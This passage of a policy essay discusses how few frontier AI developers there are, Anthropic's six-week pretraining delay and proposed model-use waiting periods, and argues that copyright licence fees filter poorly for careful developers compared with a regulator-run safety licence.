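This kind of control is easy when there are only a few leading developers, because officials can restrict much of the frontier by contacting two or three companies. Having so few developers also makes mistakes and abuses more damaging. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Transformer could not tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. With ten developers at the frontier, customers would have had more alternatives, and the government would have had less leverage over any one developer.

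A secret framework also makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. An established company can call the officials who wrote it, but a start-up may not know whether its model is covered.

### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The company planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

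A simple reading of the race model would not predict this, since a leader with rivals close behind should take fewer precautions. Anthropic may care about its reputation with staff, customers and governments, which the model leaves out. The delay may also have set the company back less than it seems. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

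The group expects more from making developers wait before using each new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If developers kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty. The group favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

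One company can adopt a short wait alone, but a longer one would probably need an agreement between companies. Three companies can agree more easily than ten, and some leaders have shown interest. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the idea and the head of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Antitrust law could hinder an agreement, because competitors that agree to release products more slowly may look like a cartel. Vipra and Korinek recommend that competition authorities say in advance which safety agreements they will allow.

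American companies could not settle safety oversight among themselves. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Cutting the number of American developers from five to three would do little to bring about such a deal.

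### Copyright payments as a way to limit entry

Even someone who wants fewer frontier developers should want the careful ones to remain, but copyright payments favour companies with money and good lawyers. Suppose one newcomer has $5 billion and spends 1% of it on safety, while another has $300 million and spends 30%. A $100 million licence would take 2% of the first company's money and a third of the second's, which is more than the second company's whole safety budget. The fee is far more likely to stop the careful company, or to make it less careful.

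Having to pay for data licences would not drive out most of the developers with poor safety grades. Meta already buys licences from News Corp and others, and xAI and Alibaba are large enough to afford them at today's prices.

The record does not fit very well with the idea that a willingness to pay copyright owners is a sign of a responsible company. Someone might argue this because a developer that respects copyright may respect safety rules too, and one with money for licences can also afford a safety team. But Anthropic, which shared the top grade in the safety index, made the largest known payment because it had taken books from pirate sites, and IBM, which had the highest transparency score, is not a big buyer of news licences.

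Anthropic's history could support either side. Korinek and Vipra describe its founders as former OpenAI employees who disagreed with that company's increasingly commercial direction. In 2021 they could train a model without paying for the text. A large upfront fee might have stopped them. The industry would then have lost a company that has pushed others on safety, but it would also have had one fewer company racing to build frontier models.

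A developer that can afford the payments can still train as fast as it likes, with as few precautions as the law allows. The publishers and authors who receive the money have neither the duty nor the expertise to check whether a buyer's models are safe. If a developer later proves reckless, the licence it bought gives nobody grounds to take away its access to the frontier. American copyright payments also hardly affect the Chinese laboratories that worry Amodei.

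A safety licence like the one Vipra and Korinek suggest would be a better filter, because a publisher deciding whether to license its archive to a start-up has no reason to consider safety. A regulator could refuse the licence to any company that failed its tests, however rich, and revoke it if an incumbent became careless. The regulator could also charge small developers less while holding them to the same standard. The events of June 2026 show how such a power can go wrong when officials use it without published rules, but legislators can write rules for a safety regulator.
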